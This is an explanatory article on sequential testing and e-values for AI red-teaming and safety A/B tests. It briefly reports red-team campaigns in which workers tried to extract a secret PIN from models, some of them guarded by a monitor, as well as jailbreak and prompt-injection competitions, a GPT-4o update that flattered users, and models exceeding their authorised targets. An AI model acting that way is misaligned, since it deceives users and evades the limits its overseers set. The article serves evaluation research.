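# Anytime-valid sequential testing and e-values for red-teaming campaigns and safety A/B tests

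## What red-teaming campaigns and safety A/B tests decide

Anytime-valid sequential testing is a group of statistical methods that let people check their data as it arrives and stop when the answer looks clear. An ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if the analyst fixes the number of observations beforehand. Sequential analysis relaxes this condition. It goes back to the 1940s, when Abraham Wald and colleagues at Columbia University devised tests for wartime quality control that could end as soon as the evidence was strong enough. Classical sequential tests still require a stopping plan chosen in advance, while anytime-valid methods keep their error rates without one.

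People who test AI systems for safety are in much the same position as those inspectors. They pay for each observation, see results one at a time, and usually have somebody waiting for a decision.

### Two streams of outcomes

A red-teaming campaign is a series of attempts to make a model produce harmful output. A judge, either a person or another model, scores each attempt as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The attack success rate is the long-run share of ones in this sequence.

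OpenAI ran a red-teaming campaign on a version of GPT-5-Mini that it had retrained to obey an operator's instructions when a user tries to override them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026, *IH-Challenge*) hired 127 remote workers to try to break the original model, the retrained model, and the retrained model with a monitor that checked its answers. A typical task was to extract a PIN that the model had been instructed to keep secret. For each system and type of task, the workers who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510.

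| System under attack | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Retrained model | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Retrained model with monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

That comes to roughly 34,000 attempts. The last two columns describe the same campaign but differ by a factor of more than twenty, because a worker with dozens of tries needs only one to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success grows to about 60%, although the attack has not improved.

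An attack success rate means little unless one observation is defined. In a public competition with 13 models, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) distinguished unscored attempts from submissions, which participants sent for judging after seeing the model's response. The success rate per submission will tend to be higher than the rate per attempt, since participants can discard failed attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded.

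A safety A/B test compares two models, or two versions of one system, on a safety measure. In a paired test, both answer the same prompts, so each prompt yields a pair of scores. *SafeStart* (2026) used this design, with 1,416 responses in each condition, to test whether a model becomes less safe when its operator switches on fewer of its internal sub-networks to save computation.

In the live form, the operator randomly assigns real users or traffic to the versions. Published examples with a stated size are scarce. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) covers two randomised trials on the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor, with 200,000 users in total, though they tested a filter for offensive comments rather than a chatbot. In one trial, the filter cut views of offensive comments by 12% and had no detectable effect on what people read or posted.

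### What hangs on the result

A red team that finds a failure has to decide whether the evidence is solid enough to report. A developer with a new version can release or block it, and can roll it back after release. Both can also keep testing, and sequential methods address that choice.

OpenAI went through most of these decisions within about a week in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o had done well in offline evaluations and a small live A/B test, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update on April 24 and 25. By April 27, it was clear that the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the next day the company began a full rollback that took around 24 hours. OpenAI has since called the release the wrong decision. Better statistics on the same data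 would not have changed that decision, because the A/B test did not measure sycophancy in enough detail.

OpenAI measured sycophancy in live use before its next major release. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports "preliminary" results from early A/B tests, in which sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less prevalent among paying users. The card does not give the number of responses behind those percentages or the rule for deciding when to read the results.

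These decisions are also frequent. OpenAI's August 2026 document on GPT-5.6 lists safety scores for GPT-5.5 Instant alongside those for its May and June updates and describes continued monitoring after launch.

### Why evaluators want to stop early

The most obvious reason is money, because human attackers need wages and bounties, and somebody has to score what they produce. Tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, are expensive for a different reason. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a single run can involve hundreds of tool calls.

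The work can also wear people down. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) studied 20 people who made 82 attempts, in 45-minute sessions, to draw harmful stereotypes out of a model. Participants reported high effort and some frustration, and one asked to finish ten minutes early. The study is small, but a campaign of thousands of attempts requires far more of this work.

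Each extra day of a live test also leaves some users with the worse version, and the evaluator may already have a fair idea which one that is. When the test involves agents, it can cause damage directly. Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased model with access to live systems could leak sensitive information or make damaging changes during the evaluation, so they had another model simulate the tools' responses.

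Some differences are also so large that a long test is wasteful. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it compared how often models went beyond their authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Suppose an evaluator had run each model only 20 times and seen ten violations from Sol and none from Astra. If the two models were equally prone to violations, all ten would come from Sol in about one in 4,600 experiments with ten violations in total, so 20 runs of each model would have been plenty.

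Nobody knows the failure rate beforehand, and it can be very low. In ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues measured disallowed self-harm content at 5.0 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who must choose one sample size for both common and rare failures will pick one that is far larger than needed for common failures or far too small for rare ones.

### The vocabulary, with one example

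A developer might want a chatbot's harm rate to be at most 1%. The harm rate is the probability that a prompt drawn by a specified method yields output that the judge scores as harmful. In this example, the evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large pool of past user requests and treats the outcomes as independent.

The null hypothesis is the claim that the evaluator tries to refute, in this example that a model's harm rate is at most 1%. If the rate is exactly 1%, 1,000 prompts should produce about ten harmful outputs, but chance alone will often produce twelve or thirteen. The evaluator therefore needs a cut-off, and chooses it by deciding how often to tolerate rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. The probability of that mistake is called the false-alarm rate or Type I error rate, written α, and most researchers set it at 5%. Rejecting the null at 16 or more harmful outputs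 meets that limit, because a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% produces that many only 4.8% of the time.

Now suppose that 18 outputs are harmful. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Calculated for the case within the null that fits the data best, here a rate of exactly 1%, it is 0.014. Readers often mistake this number for the probability that the model is safe. Rejecting the null whenever the p-value is at most 0.05 gives the same decisions as the cut-off of 16.

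A confidence interval gives a range for the harm rate instead of a verdict. If the experiment were repeated many times, the method used to compute a 95% interval would produce ranges that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. For 18 harmful outputs in 1,000, the interval is about 1.1% to 2.8%.

Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a specified alternative is true. If the true harm rate is 2%, double the limit, this test detects the problem 85% of the time. At 1.5% it does so only 43% of the time, so a model with one and a half times the allowed harm rate would pass more often than not.

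### Two errors and two nulls

A missed harm and a false alarm are seldom equally serious. If a developer misses a harm, it reaches users, possibly millions of them, before anyone notices. A false alarm causes a delay and takes up some engineers' time. For a new product, this difference is mostly enough to justify caution.

Holding back a new version can itself do harm if that version is safer. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with and without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) written with teenagers in mind, over 32,555 simulated conversations on mental health and related topics. The failure rate on its safety criteria was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it. A developer who held back a change like that because of a false alarm would leave teenagers with the worse system.

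The test above limits false alarms to 5% but sets no limit on missed harms, whose probability depends on the sample size. With the sample size used here, the test misses the harm 15% of the time if the true rate is 2% and 57% of the time if it is 1.5%. So if the evaluator sees nine harmful outputs and fails to reject "at most 1%", the true rate may still be above 1%.

To support that claim, the evaluator has to reverse the null hypothesis and try to refute "the harm rate is above 1%". This requires four or fewer harmful outputs in 1,000, because a model with a true harm rate of 1% produces so few just 2.9% of the time, while it produces five or fewer 6.6% of the time. A false alarm in this second test means declaring an unsafe model safe, so α now limits the error that safety teams usually fear most. Anything from 5 to 15 harmful outputs supports neither claim. A good model can also fail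 to qualify, since one with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only about 44% of the time.

Developers' reports often use the first kind of null where a reader might want the second. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI attributed its main chat model's lower scores in three harm categories to "natural noise" because the drops were not statistically significant, while acknowledging significant drops in two others. The GPT-5.5 system card similarly describes the regressions in most categories as not statistically significant. Noise may well be the right explanation, but the null in such a comparison is "no change", and a small test will fail to reject it even when the new model is somewhat worse.

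For its main comparison, *SafeStart* instead declared a margin of three percentage points. It counted its remedy as no worse than the original model only if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the change in unsafe responses fell below that margin. This amounts to testing, at α = 5%, the null hypothesis that the remedy is worse by three points or more.

Williams and colleagues did something similar for uncatalogued kinds of misbehaviour. They tested the null hypothesis that some new type occurred in at least about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic. In a sample of roughly 700,000 items, a type that common should appear about 20 times and has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new types brought the total risk of error to 5%. The audit found no new types. The conclusion depends on the audit never missing a type that appears ten times or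 more, which the researchers assumed and could check against only one past case.

When a test finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends heavily on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that for common harms, finding no failures on a benchmark of modest size can be stronger evidence than one reproduced failure, but that for rare catastrophic harms, current benchmarks are several orders of magnitude too small.

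### The promise behind the numbers

All the error rates in the 1,000-prompt example hold only if the evaluator chose the number 1,000 in advance and kept to it. A test with this condition is called a fixed-sample test. Some live tests keep to a plan. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran each A/B test of Meta's social chat models for seven days, though they measured user engagement, not safety.

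Red-teaming campaigns rarely fix the number of attempts in advance. Workers hired by Guo and colleagues made about 33 attempts per task on the original model and 52 on the retrained one, which the researchers interpreted as extra effort against a harder target. People who continue or give up depending on their results are following a stopping rule, which is any rule for ending data collection that uses only the data seen so far. Another example is "Check the p-value after every 100 prompts and stop once it drops below 0.05." An evaluator who follows this rule has several chances to get a false alarm, so the real false-alarm rate rises above 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) avoids this by replacing the p-value with a running statistic built from e-values, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α under any stopping rule.

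## How repeated looks at a p-value create false findings

Suppose a model has a harm rate of exactly 1%, so the null hypothesis "at most 1%" is true. An evaluator plans to run 1,000 prompts, computes the p-value after each one, and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05. A single harmful output in the first five prompts is enough to stop the test, because a model with this harm rate has only a 4.9% chance of producing one or more harmful outputs in five prompts. After five prompts, the chance of a false finding is therefore already almost the 5% that was meant to cover all 1,000.

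If the first five outputs are harmless, testing continues. A second harmful output by prompt 35 or a third by prompt 82 would also bring the p-value below 0.05. These two possibilities add 3.4 and 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, bringing it to almost 11% with more than 900 prompts left.

Each p-value is valid for an evaluator who planned to stop at that prompt. This evaluator instead stops at the first significant result, so a false alarm at any look becomes a false finding. Most early false alarms would lose significance if testing continued to 1,000 prompts, but the evaluator has already stopped and reported the result.

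### How fast the error grows

Evaluators more often check after each batch than after each prompt. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the effect of repeated testing in a 1969 paper, *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces some of their results, and *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives a longer list that agrees with them. The middle column below shows Pocock's figures for a true null hypothesis when all the data so far are tested at the 5% level after each equal batch. The last column shows the corresponding figures if each test used only new data.

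| Number of looks | False-alarm rate | Rate with separate data at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 14% |
| 4 | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | almost 100% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The real rate climbs more slowly because successive looks share most of their data. At the second look, the evaluator has already tested half the observations, so a result that was not significant at the first look will usually not be significant at the second. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study with two groups and 100 looks. The false-alarm rate was 37.6%, almost the same as in the middle column.

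These figures are for normally distributed measurements. Armitage and his colleagues also covered yes/no outcomes, testing after every observation whether the two answers were equally likely. According to Ludbrook's table, the false-alarm rate is then 5.5% after ten observations, 17.1% after 50 and 22.7% after 100. Statistics in Seattle's blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reports 5.7%, 17.3% and 22.7% from 10,000 simulated runs. These rates are lower than those for normal measurements because very small samples cannot produce an alarm in this test. Five identical answers in a row have a p-value of 0.06, so none of the first five looks can raise a false alarm. Tests for rare harms can give false alarms from the first few looks, as the 1% example shows.

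### Why unlimited looks always succeed

The last row of the table is a theorem. Why it holds is easier to see if we measure the evidence as a z-score, which is the observed result minus the result expected under the null hypothesis, divided by the standard error. A two-sided 5% test rejects the null hypothesis when the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If the null hypothesis is true, the z-score fluctuates around zero as data accumulate. Its values at sample sizes m and n, with m the smaller, have a correlation of √(m/n). The correlation is only 0.1 between 100 and 10,000 prompts, because the first 100 make up just 1% of the later total, and it is the same between 10,000 and a million. Each hundredfold increase in sample size therefore gives the evaluator a nearly independent 5% chance of a false alarm, and an evaluator who never stops testing will eventually get one with probability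 1.

By the law of the iterated logarithm, the highest peaks of the z-score grow like √(2 log log n) with probability one, where n is the number of observations. This curve grows without limit, so the z-score will pass 1.96, or any other fixed cut-off, infinitely often. But the curve grows very slowly, reaching 1.96 at about 900 observations, 2.3 at a million and 2.5 at a billion. A stricter fixed cut-off can therefore delay a false finding for a long time, but it cannot prevent one in a test that never ends.

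*Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) used this argument to describe an unscrupulous experimenter who samples until an unwary statistician has to reject a true null hypothesis. Robbins added that this doesn't require bad faith, since the experimenter and the statistician are often the same person. As a compromise, he suggested agreeing on a minimum and a maximum sample size. His bound on the resulting error depends on the ratio between the two, which fits the correlation argument above. Stopping anywhere between 900 and 1,000 prompts is much less likely to produce a false finding than stopping anywhere between 10 and 1,000.

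Some statisticians object that the reason for stopping should not affect what the data mean. Likelihood methods, which compare how well each hypothesis predicts the data, and Bayesian methods with a fixed prior give the same answer whatever the stopping rule. This is a serious position about evidence, but it does not justify the ordinary p-value, because an evaluator who acts whenever p falls below 0.05 will still raise false alarms at the rates in the table.

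### Two equally safe models

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, both have a harm rate of 10%. An evaluator gives each chatbot 50 new, randomly drawn prompts at a time, up to 500 per model. After every batch, the evaluator compares the cumulative totals using a standard test for two proportions. Here is one invented but quite ordinary run.

| Prompts per model | Harmful outputs from A | Harmful outputs from B | p-value |
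|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 14 | 8 | 0.18 |
| 150 | 20 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 27 | 14 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 52 | 49 | 0.75 |

An evaluator who stops at the first p-value below 0.05 never sees the last row. They will report harm rates of 13.5% for A and 7% for B, and a reader will conclude that A is almost twice as harmful. The steady fall in the p-value over the first four looks makes the finding more persuasive, but it reflects only one lucky streak that stays in the running total.

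With ten looks, about 19 in 100 comparisons of equally safe models would end in a finding like this one, compared with five in 100 if the evaluator tested only once, at 500 prompts. Checking in bigger batches, after every 100 prompts, reduces the number of looks to five but still gives a false-alarm rate of 14%. A team that accepts every model change whose running comparison crosses the significance threshold will also accept some that do nothing.

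Pocock's remedy was a group-sequential design, in which the analyst fixes the number of looks in advance and uses a stricter cut-off at each one, about 1% for ten looks. The evaluator in this example would have needed a p-value of about 0.01 to stop at prompt 200, and so would have continued testing.

### What it looks like in AI evaluation

The simplest form of repeated looking is adding prompts until the gap between two models becomes significant. For example, a researcher compares the models on 500 prompts, gets a p-value of 0.09 and runs another 250. Ludbrook describes the same habit in laboratories, where researchers who just miss significance keep adding a few experiments until they reach P = 0.05 or give up.

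Language models add another way to create false findings, because they can answer the same prompt many times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's answers to a given question from the noise in the choice of questions. Extra runs with new random seeds reduce only the first kind. If an evaluator counts each run as a new prompt and keeps adding seeds until a gap is significant, the standard error is too small and the evaluator tests against it repeatedly. Training curves carry a similar risk, because researchers score successive versions of a model on the same questions. A model may stay ahead at every step because of one lucky choice of questions, so its repeated wins are not independent evidence.

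A red-teamer can also end a campaign as soon as the success rate looks impressive. In the extreme case, they stop at the first successful attack and report one divided by the number of attempts as the success rate. For an attack that really works 1% of the time, the rates reported this way average 4.7%. A few early successes cause most of the inflation, because a success on the second attempt counts as a 50% success rate. Pooling successes and attempts across many such campaigns removes most of the bias, but only if the total includes the unlucky campaigns.

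Nguyen and colleagues describe a common definition of the success rate that counts a request as broken if any response within a fixed budget succeeds. Stopping at a success is harmless under this definition because further attempts cannot change the verdict. But the budget matters a great deal. In one of their experiments, an attack that rewrites the request beat a fictional-scenario attack by 32 percentage points under the original settings, and lost by 50 points after the researchers changed the number of allowed responses and the structure of the rewriting search. Someone who chose the settings after seeing both results could have declared either attack the winner.

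Developers can bias a result toward reassurance by extending only the disappointing runs. In the earlier 1,000-prompt test for a harm rate below 1%, a model with a rate of exactly 1% passes by luck 2.9% of the time. The developer runs another 1,000 prompts only if the model fails, then applies the ordinary cut-off for 2,000 prompts, which is twelve harmful outputs. The chance of passing at either stage is 5.6%, nearly double, and a third attempt would raise it again.

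Dashboards for live tests tempt people to check the results repeatedly. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) show a dashboard from a commercial A/B testing platform during an A/A test, in which both groups of users received the same version. The displayed "chance to beat baseline" still rose above 95% at one point. They found that continuous monitoring can more than double the false-alarm rate within 10,000 observations. They thought users were right to want to stop early and that the statistics should be changed to allow it.

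### How common it is

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI evaluators stop, continue or extend a test because of its results. The best figures come from medicine in the 1970s. Pocock reports a survey of 50 randomly chosen cancer trials, with replies from 40. Investigators had set the number of patients in advance in 34 of those 40 trials, but had already analysed interim results in 33 of the 40. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

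Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with explaining to doctors, in two pages and two simple tables, how repeated looks at a p-value create false findings. American and European drug regulators did not publish guidance endorsing planned interim analyses until 1998, 24 years after his article.

The evidence on AI is indirect. Guo and colleagues' red-teamers made more attempts against the harder target, which shows that effort can depend on results, but this isn't evidence about when researchers end a study. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Arawjo also found that almost none of the tools for small AI evaluations quantify uncertainty. Researchers whose paper has no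 p-value cannot have stopped at a significant one, but they may have stopped when the gap looked big enough, which is the same practice with an unstated cut-off.

The problem may well be widespread, because results arrive within minutes, another batch of prompts is often cheap, and an evaluator can extend a run without anyone else knowing. Some evaluators clearly want to stop based on the data, since *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents a software package that ends an evaluation once its estimate is precise enough. Following that declared rule is very different from waiting for a favourable result, and we can only guess how often evaluators do the latter.

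### Why error bars do not cure it

Arawjo notes that proposed guidelines from the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators to report uncertainty, including confidence intervals. This is good advice for a test with a fixed sample size, and it would improve many of the papers that now report only a percentage. But it does not correct for repeated looks. A 95% interval for a difference excludes zero in essentially the same cases in which the p-value is below 0.05, so an evaluator who keeps testing until the interval excludes zero is following essentially the same stopping rule as one who waits for a p-value below 0.05.

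In the chatbot example, the 95% interval at 200 prompts runs from 0.6 to 12.4 percentage points, although the true difference is zero. If evaluators check ten times and stop whenever the interval excludes zero, about 19% of the intervals they report will miss the true difference, almost four times the nominal 5%. Patra and Jha make the general point that a 95% interval loses its guarantee when the analyst reports it because it excluded zero.

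The estimate at the centre of the interval is also unreliable, even when a real difference exists. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, simulates trials with up to ten looks and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. Among the trials that reached significance, the average estimate was 0.53. The simulation already used the stricter cut-off that keeps false alarms at 5%, so controlling the error rate does not by itself correct the estimate. A safety team that stops at the first clear improvement should expect later data to show a smaller one.

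More data can make false findings more likely if the error bars leave out part of the uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that ordinary 95% intervals contain the true value less often as the number of prompts grows, because they ignore variation due to the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. The interval shrinks while that part of the error stays the same size. If a judge favours one model's style, an evaluator who keeps adding prompts will eventually find a significant difference in safety, even if the models are equally safe.

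Even with a perfect judge, an ordinary confidence interval narrows too quickly for someone who may stop at any time. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the estimate's largest deviations from the true value shrink only like √(log log n / n), so the interval will eventually exclude the true value. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) concludes that an interval meant to hold at every sample size at once cannot shrink faster than √(log log n / n), so it has to be wider than the error bars that evaluators normally report.

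## Measuring evidence by betting: e-values and e-processes

Repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value raises the false-alarm rate, but a gambler at a fair table gains no advantage by repeatedly checking their winnings to decide when to leave. Someone who starts with one dollar, bets at fair odds and cannot borrow will leave with at most one dollar on average, whatever stopping rule they use. Schemes for beating the casino, such as doubling the stake after every loss, need unlimited credit.

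In testing by betting, the evaluator bets play money on the outcome of each prompt, at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. If they get rich, either they were very lucky or the null hypothesis is false. Their wealth measures the evidence against the null hypothesis, and they can check it as often as they like.

### One bet per prompt

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model's harm rate is at most 1%, and the evaluator suspects that it is about 5%. If the rate is exactly 1%, a one-dollar ticket that pays out only when the next output is harmful is fair if it pays $100. Before each prompt, the evaluator spends 4.04% of their current wealth on these tickets. This leaves them with 95.96% of that wealth if the output is clean, and 500% if it is harmful, because the tickets then pay out 404% on top of what they kept.

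Each harm therefore multiplies wealth by 5, and each clean answer multiplies it by 0.9596. These factors are likelihood ratios: the probability of the outcome under the alternative, divided by its probability under the null. That is 0.05/0.01 for a harm and 0.95/0.99 for a clean answer. Starting from 1, wealth after n prompts with k harms is

W = 5^k × 0.9596^(n − k).

If the harm rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1, so the game is fair. Here is one possible campaign, in which prompts 4, 9 and 20 produce harmful output.

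| Prompts so far | Harms so far | Wealth | Ordinary p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.4 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 18.7 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 2 | 18.0 | 0.004 |
| 19 | 2 | 12.4 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 3 | 62.0 | 0.001 |

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 20 (1/0.05). Two harms in 10 prompts give a wealth of about 18, so the campaign continues. Three harms in 20 prompts give about 62, so it ends and the evaluator rejects the null. An evaluator who watched the ordinary p-value would have stopped at prompt 4.

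Early luck has much less effect on the betting test. It never rejects after only one harm. To reject after two harms, the second must occur by prompt 7, and to reject after three, the third must occur by prompt 47. With the running p-value, those cutoffs were prompts 35 and 82.

### E-values, test supermartingales and e-processes

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe it as a contract in which a sceptic pays one dollar up front and receives E dollars, where E is the e-value, once the data are in. Anyone who believes the null hypothesis should be willing to sell this contract, since they expect to pay out no more than they receive. A large e-value is evidence against the null. A small one means only that the bet lost money, perhaps because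 the null is true or because the bet was poorly chosen.

In the example, wealth after any fixed number of prompts is an e-value, but it also has a stronger property. However the campaign has gone so far, the expected wealth after the next prompt is no greater than the current wealth:

E[Wₙ₊₁ | first n outcomes] ≤ Wₙ.

A nonnegative process that starts at 1 and has this property is a test supermartingale. If the two sides are always equal, it is a test martingale.

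An e-process is a running statistic that is an e-value at every stopping time. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but some e-processes are not supermartingales. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain e-processes with parallel games. The evaluator plays a separate game against each distribution in the null hypothesis, using the same outcomes in every game, and reports only the smallest fortune. If the null hypothesis is true, one of the games is against the true distribution, and the fortune from that game has an expected value of at most 1. The smallest fortune is never larger, so its expected value is also at most 1.

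This detour is necessary for some null hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that the order of the results carries no information. A gambler who sees every result and plays a single game against this whole hypothesis can never make money, but an e-process against it can grow.

### Why wealth seldom reaches 20

Ville's inequality limits how often an e-process becomes large by luck. If the null hypothesis is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

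P(Wₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

To prove this, suppose the evaluator stops as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, or at some large prompt number N if it hasn't by then. Because this is a stopping rule, expected wealth at the stop is at most 1. For a supermartingale, this holds because every bet before the stop is fair or unfavourable and there are no bets after it, so no prompt can raise expected wealth.

Let A be the probability that wealth reaches 1/α by prompt N. If it does, the evaluator stops with at least 1/α, and otherwise they stop with at least 0, so expected wealth is at least A/α. Since expected wealth is also at most 1, A cannot exceed α. This is true for every N, so it is also true for a campaign that never ends. For example, with α = 5%, if more than one gambler in 20 left with at least $20, the gamblers would leave with more than $1 on average.

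The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 1/α. They may also stop for any other reason, such as running out of budget or the red team losing interest, without raising the false-alarm rate. The actual false-alarm rate is often below α because wealth usually jumps past the threshold. The jumps are large in the example because each harm multiplies wealth by 5. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% has only about a 3% chance of ever triggering a rejection.

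Wealth also gives a p-value that an evaluator can safely monitor. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest wealth so far, or 1 if that is smaller. It drops to α or below only if wealth has reached 1/α at some point, and by Ville's inequality, under the null this happens with probability at most α. In the campaign above, it is 0.053 after 10 prompts and 0.016 after 20, compared with ordinary p-values of 0.004 and 0.001.

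The always-valid p-value can never rise, so it is still 0.053 at prompt 19 even though wealth has dropped by a third since its peak. Ramdas and Wang think this can exaggerate the evidence, much like judging a company by its highest-ever value.

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, prove that a test which limits the chance of ever making an error to α also limits it to α at any time chosen in hindsight. After a campaign, an evaluator can therefore report whether the test had rejected by the halfway point. E-values do not allow the same choice in hindsight. Wealth at its highest point is not an e-value, because its expected value can exceed 1.

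### Where the ideas came from

The French mathematician Jean Ville introduced test martingales and proved the inequality in 1939. He used betting strategies to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of random sequences, not to test hypotheses. Wald's wartime tests multiply likelihood ratios as in the harm-rate example, but Wald wanted a single stopping rule that reaches a decision quickly with set error rates. In the late 1960s, Herbert Robbins and his colleagues developed tests that an analyst can continue indefinitely, along with the corresponding intervals, called confidence sequences.

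Ramdas and Wang credit Vladimir Vovk with leading the modern revival from 1993 onwards. Vovk and Glenn Shafer rebuilt probability theory on betting games, and in 2019 Shafer argued that scientists should use bets to communicate their results. That same year, Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen showed in *Safe Testing* how to construct e-values that grow as fast as possible, even when the null hypothesis contains many distributions. Vovk and Ruodu Wang worked out how to combine e-values and how to convert them to and from p-values. Aaditya Ramdas and several groups of co-authors extended the methods to problems without a standard likelihood and proved that martingales are unavoidable in this field. These researchers used different names for the same object until five of them agreed on "e-value" in a 2020 video call.

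### Harm rates below 1%

The null hypothesis in the example is "at most 1%", but the odds are fair only at exactly 1%. At a harm rate of p, the average multiplier is

5p + 0.9596 × (1 − p) = 0.9596 + 4.0404p,

which is at most 1 whenever p is at most 1%. At a rate of 0.5%, it is 0.98, so the evaluator loses about 2% of their wealth per prompt on average. A single game therefore covers every rate in the null. The rate does not even have to stay constant, as long as each prompt's chance of harm, given everything that came before, is at most 1%.

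Extending a test from the boundary to everything below it can be harder. Researchers had assumed that this would work for the sequential t-test, which compares a mean with zero when the spread of the data is unknown, but nobody had a proof until *Supermartingales for One-Sided Tests* (Grünwald and Koolen, 2025) provided one. The paper also gives a general condition for the extension to work. At each sample size, there must be a summary of the data that captures everything relevant to the quantity being tested, and the likelihood ratio must never fall as this summary rises. In the harm-rate test, the number of harms is such a summary.

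### How to choose the bets

Ville's inequality holds even for bad bets, so a bad bet does not raise the false-alarm rate, but it can waste nearly all the evidence. In the earlier 1,000-prompt test, 18 harmful outputs gave a p-value of 0.014. A bet on a harm rate of 5% would have turned the same outcomes into a wealth of 0.00001, while a bet on 2% would have ended at about 12. With the 5% bet, each harmful output offsets the losses from only 39 clean ones, so wealth grows in the long run only if the harm rate is above about 2.5%.

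Choosing the bet with the highest expected wealth under the alternative would be ruinous. If the harm rate is 5%, that bet puts everything on a harm, which Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues call "betting the farm". Wealth is multiplied by 100 with probability 5% and by 0 otherwise, for an average of 5, but the first clean answer bankrupts the evaluator, who can't recover however strong the later evidence is.

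John Kelly proposed a better criterion in 1956, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Successive bets multiply, so their logarithms add, and over many prompts the average logarithm settles near its expected value. If this value is g per prompt, wealth grows roughly like e^(gn). The highest possible g comes from the likelihood ratio between the true distribution and the null. For a true harm rate of 5%, this means staking 4.04% of wealth on each prompt, exactly as in the example. The growth rate is then

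g = 0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln 0.9596 ≈ 0.041,

and wealth reaches 20 after roughly ln 20 / 0.041, or about 73 prompts. The next table gives the typical change in wealth over 100 prompts, calculated as e^(100g), for two different bets.

| True harm rate | Bet on 2% | Bet on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 0.73 | × 0.08 |
| 2% | × 1.5 | × 0.44 |
| 5% | × 12 | × 62 |

The bet on 5% loses money against a model with a true rate of 2%, even though 2% is double the limit. Low wealth is therefore not evidence that the model is safe.

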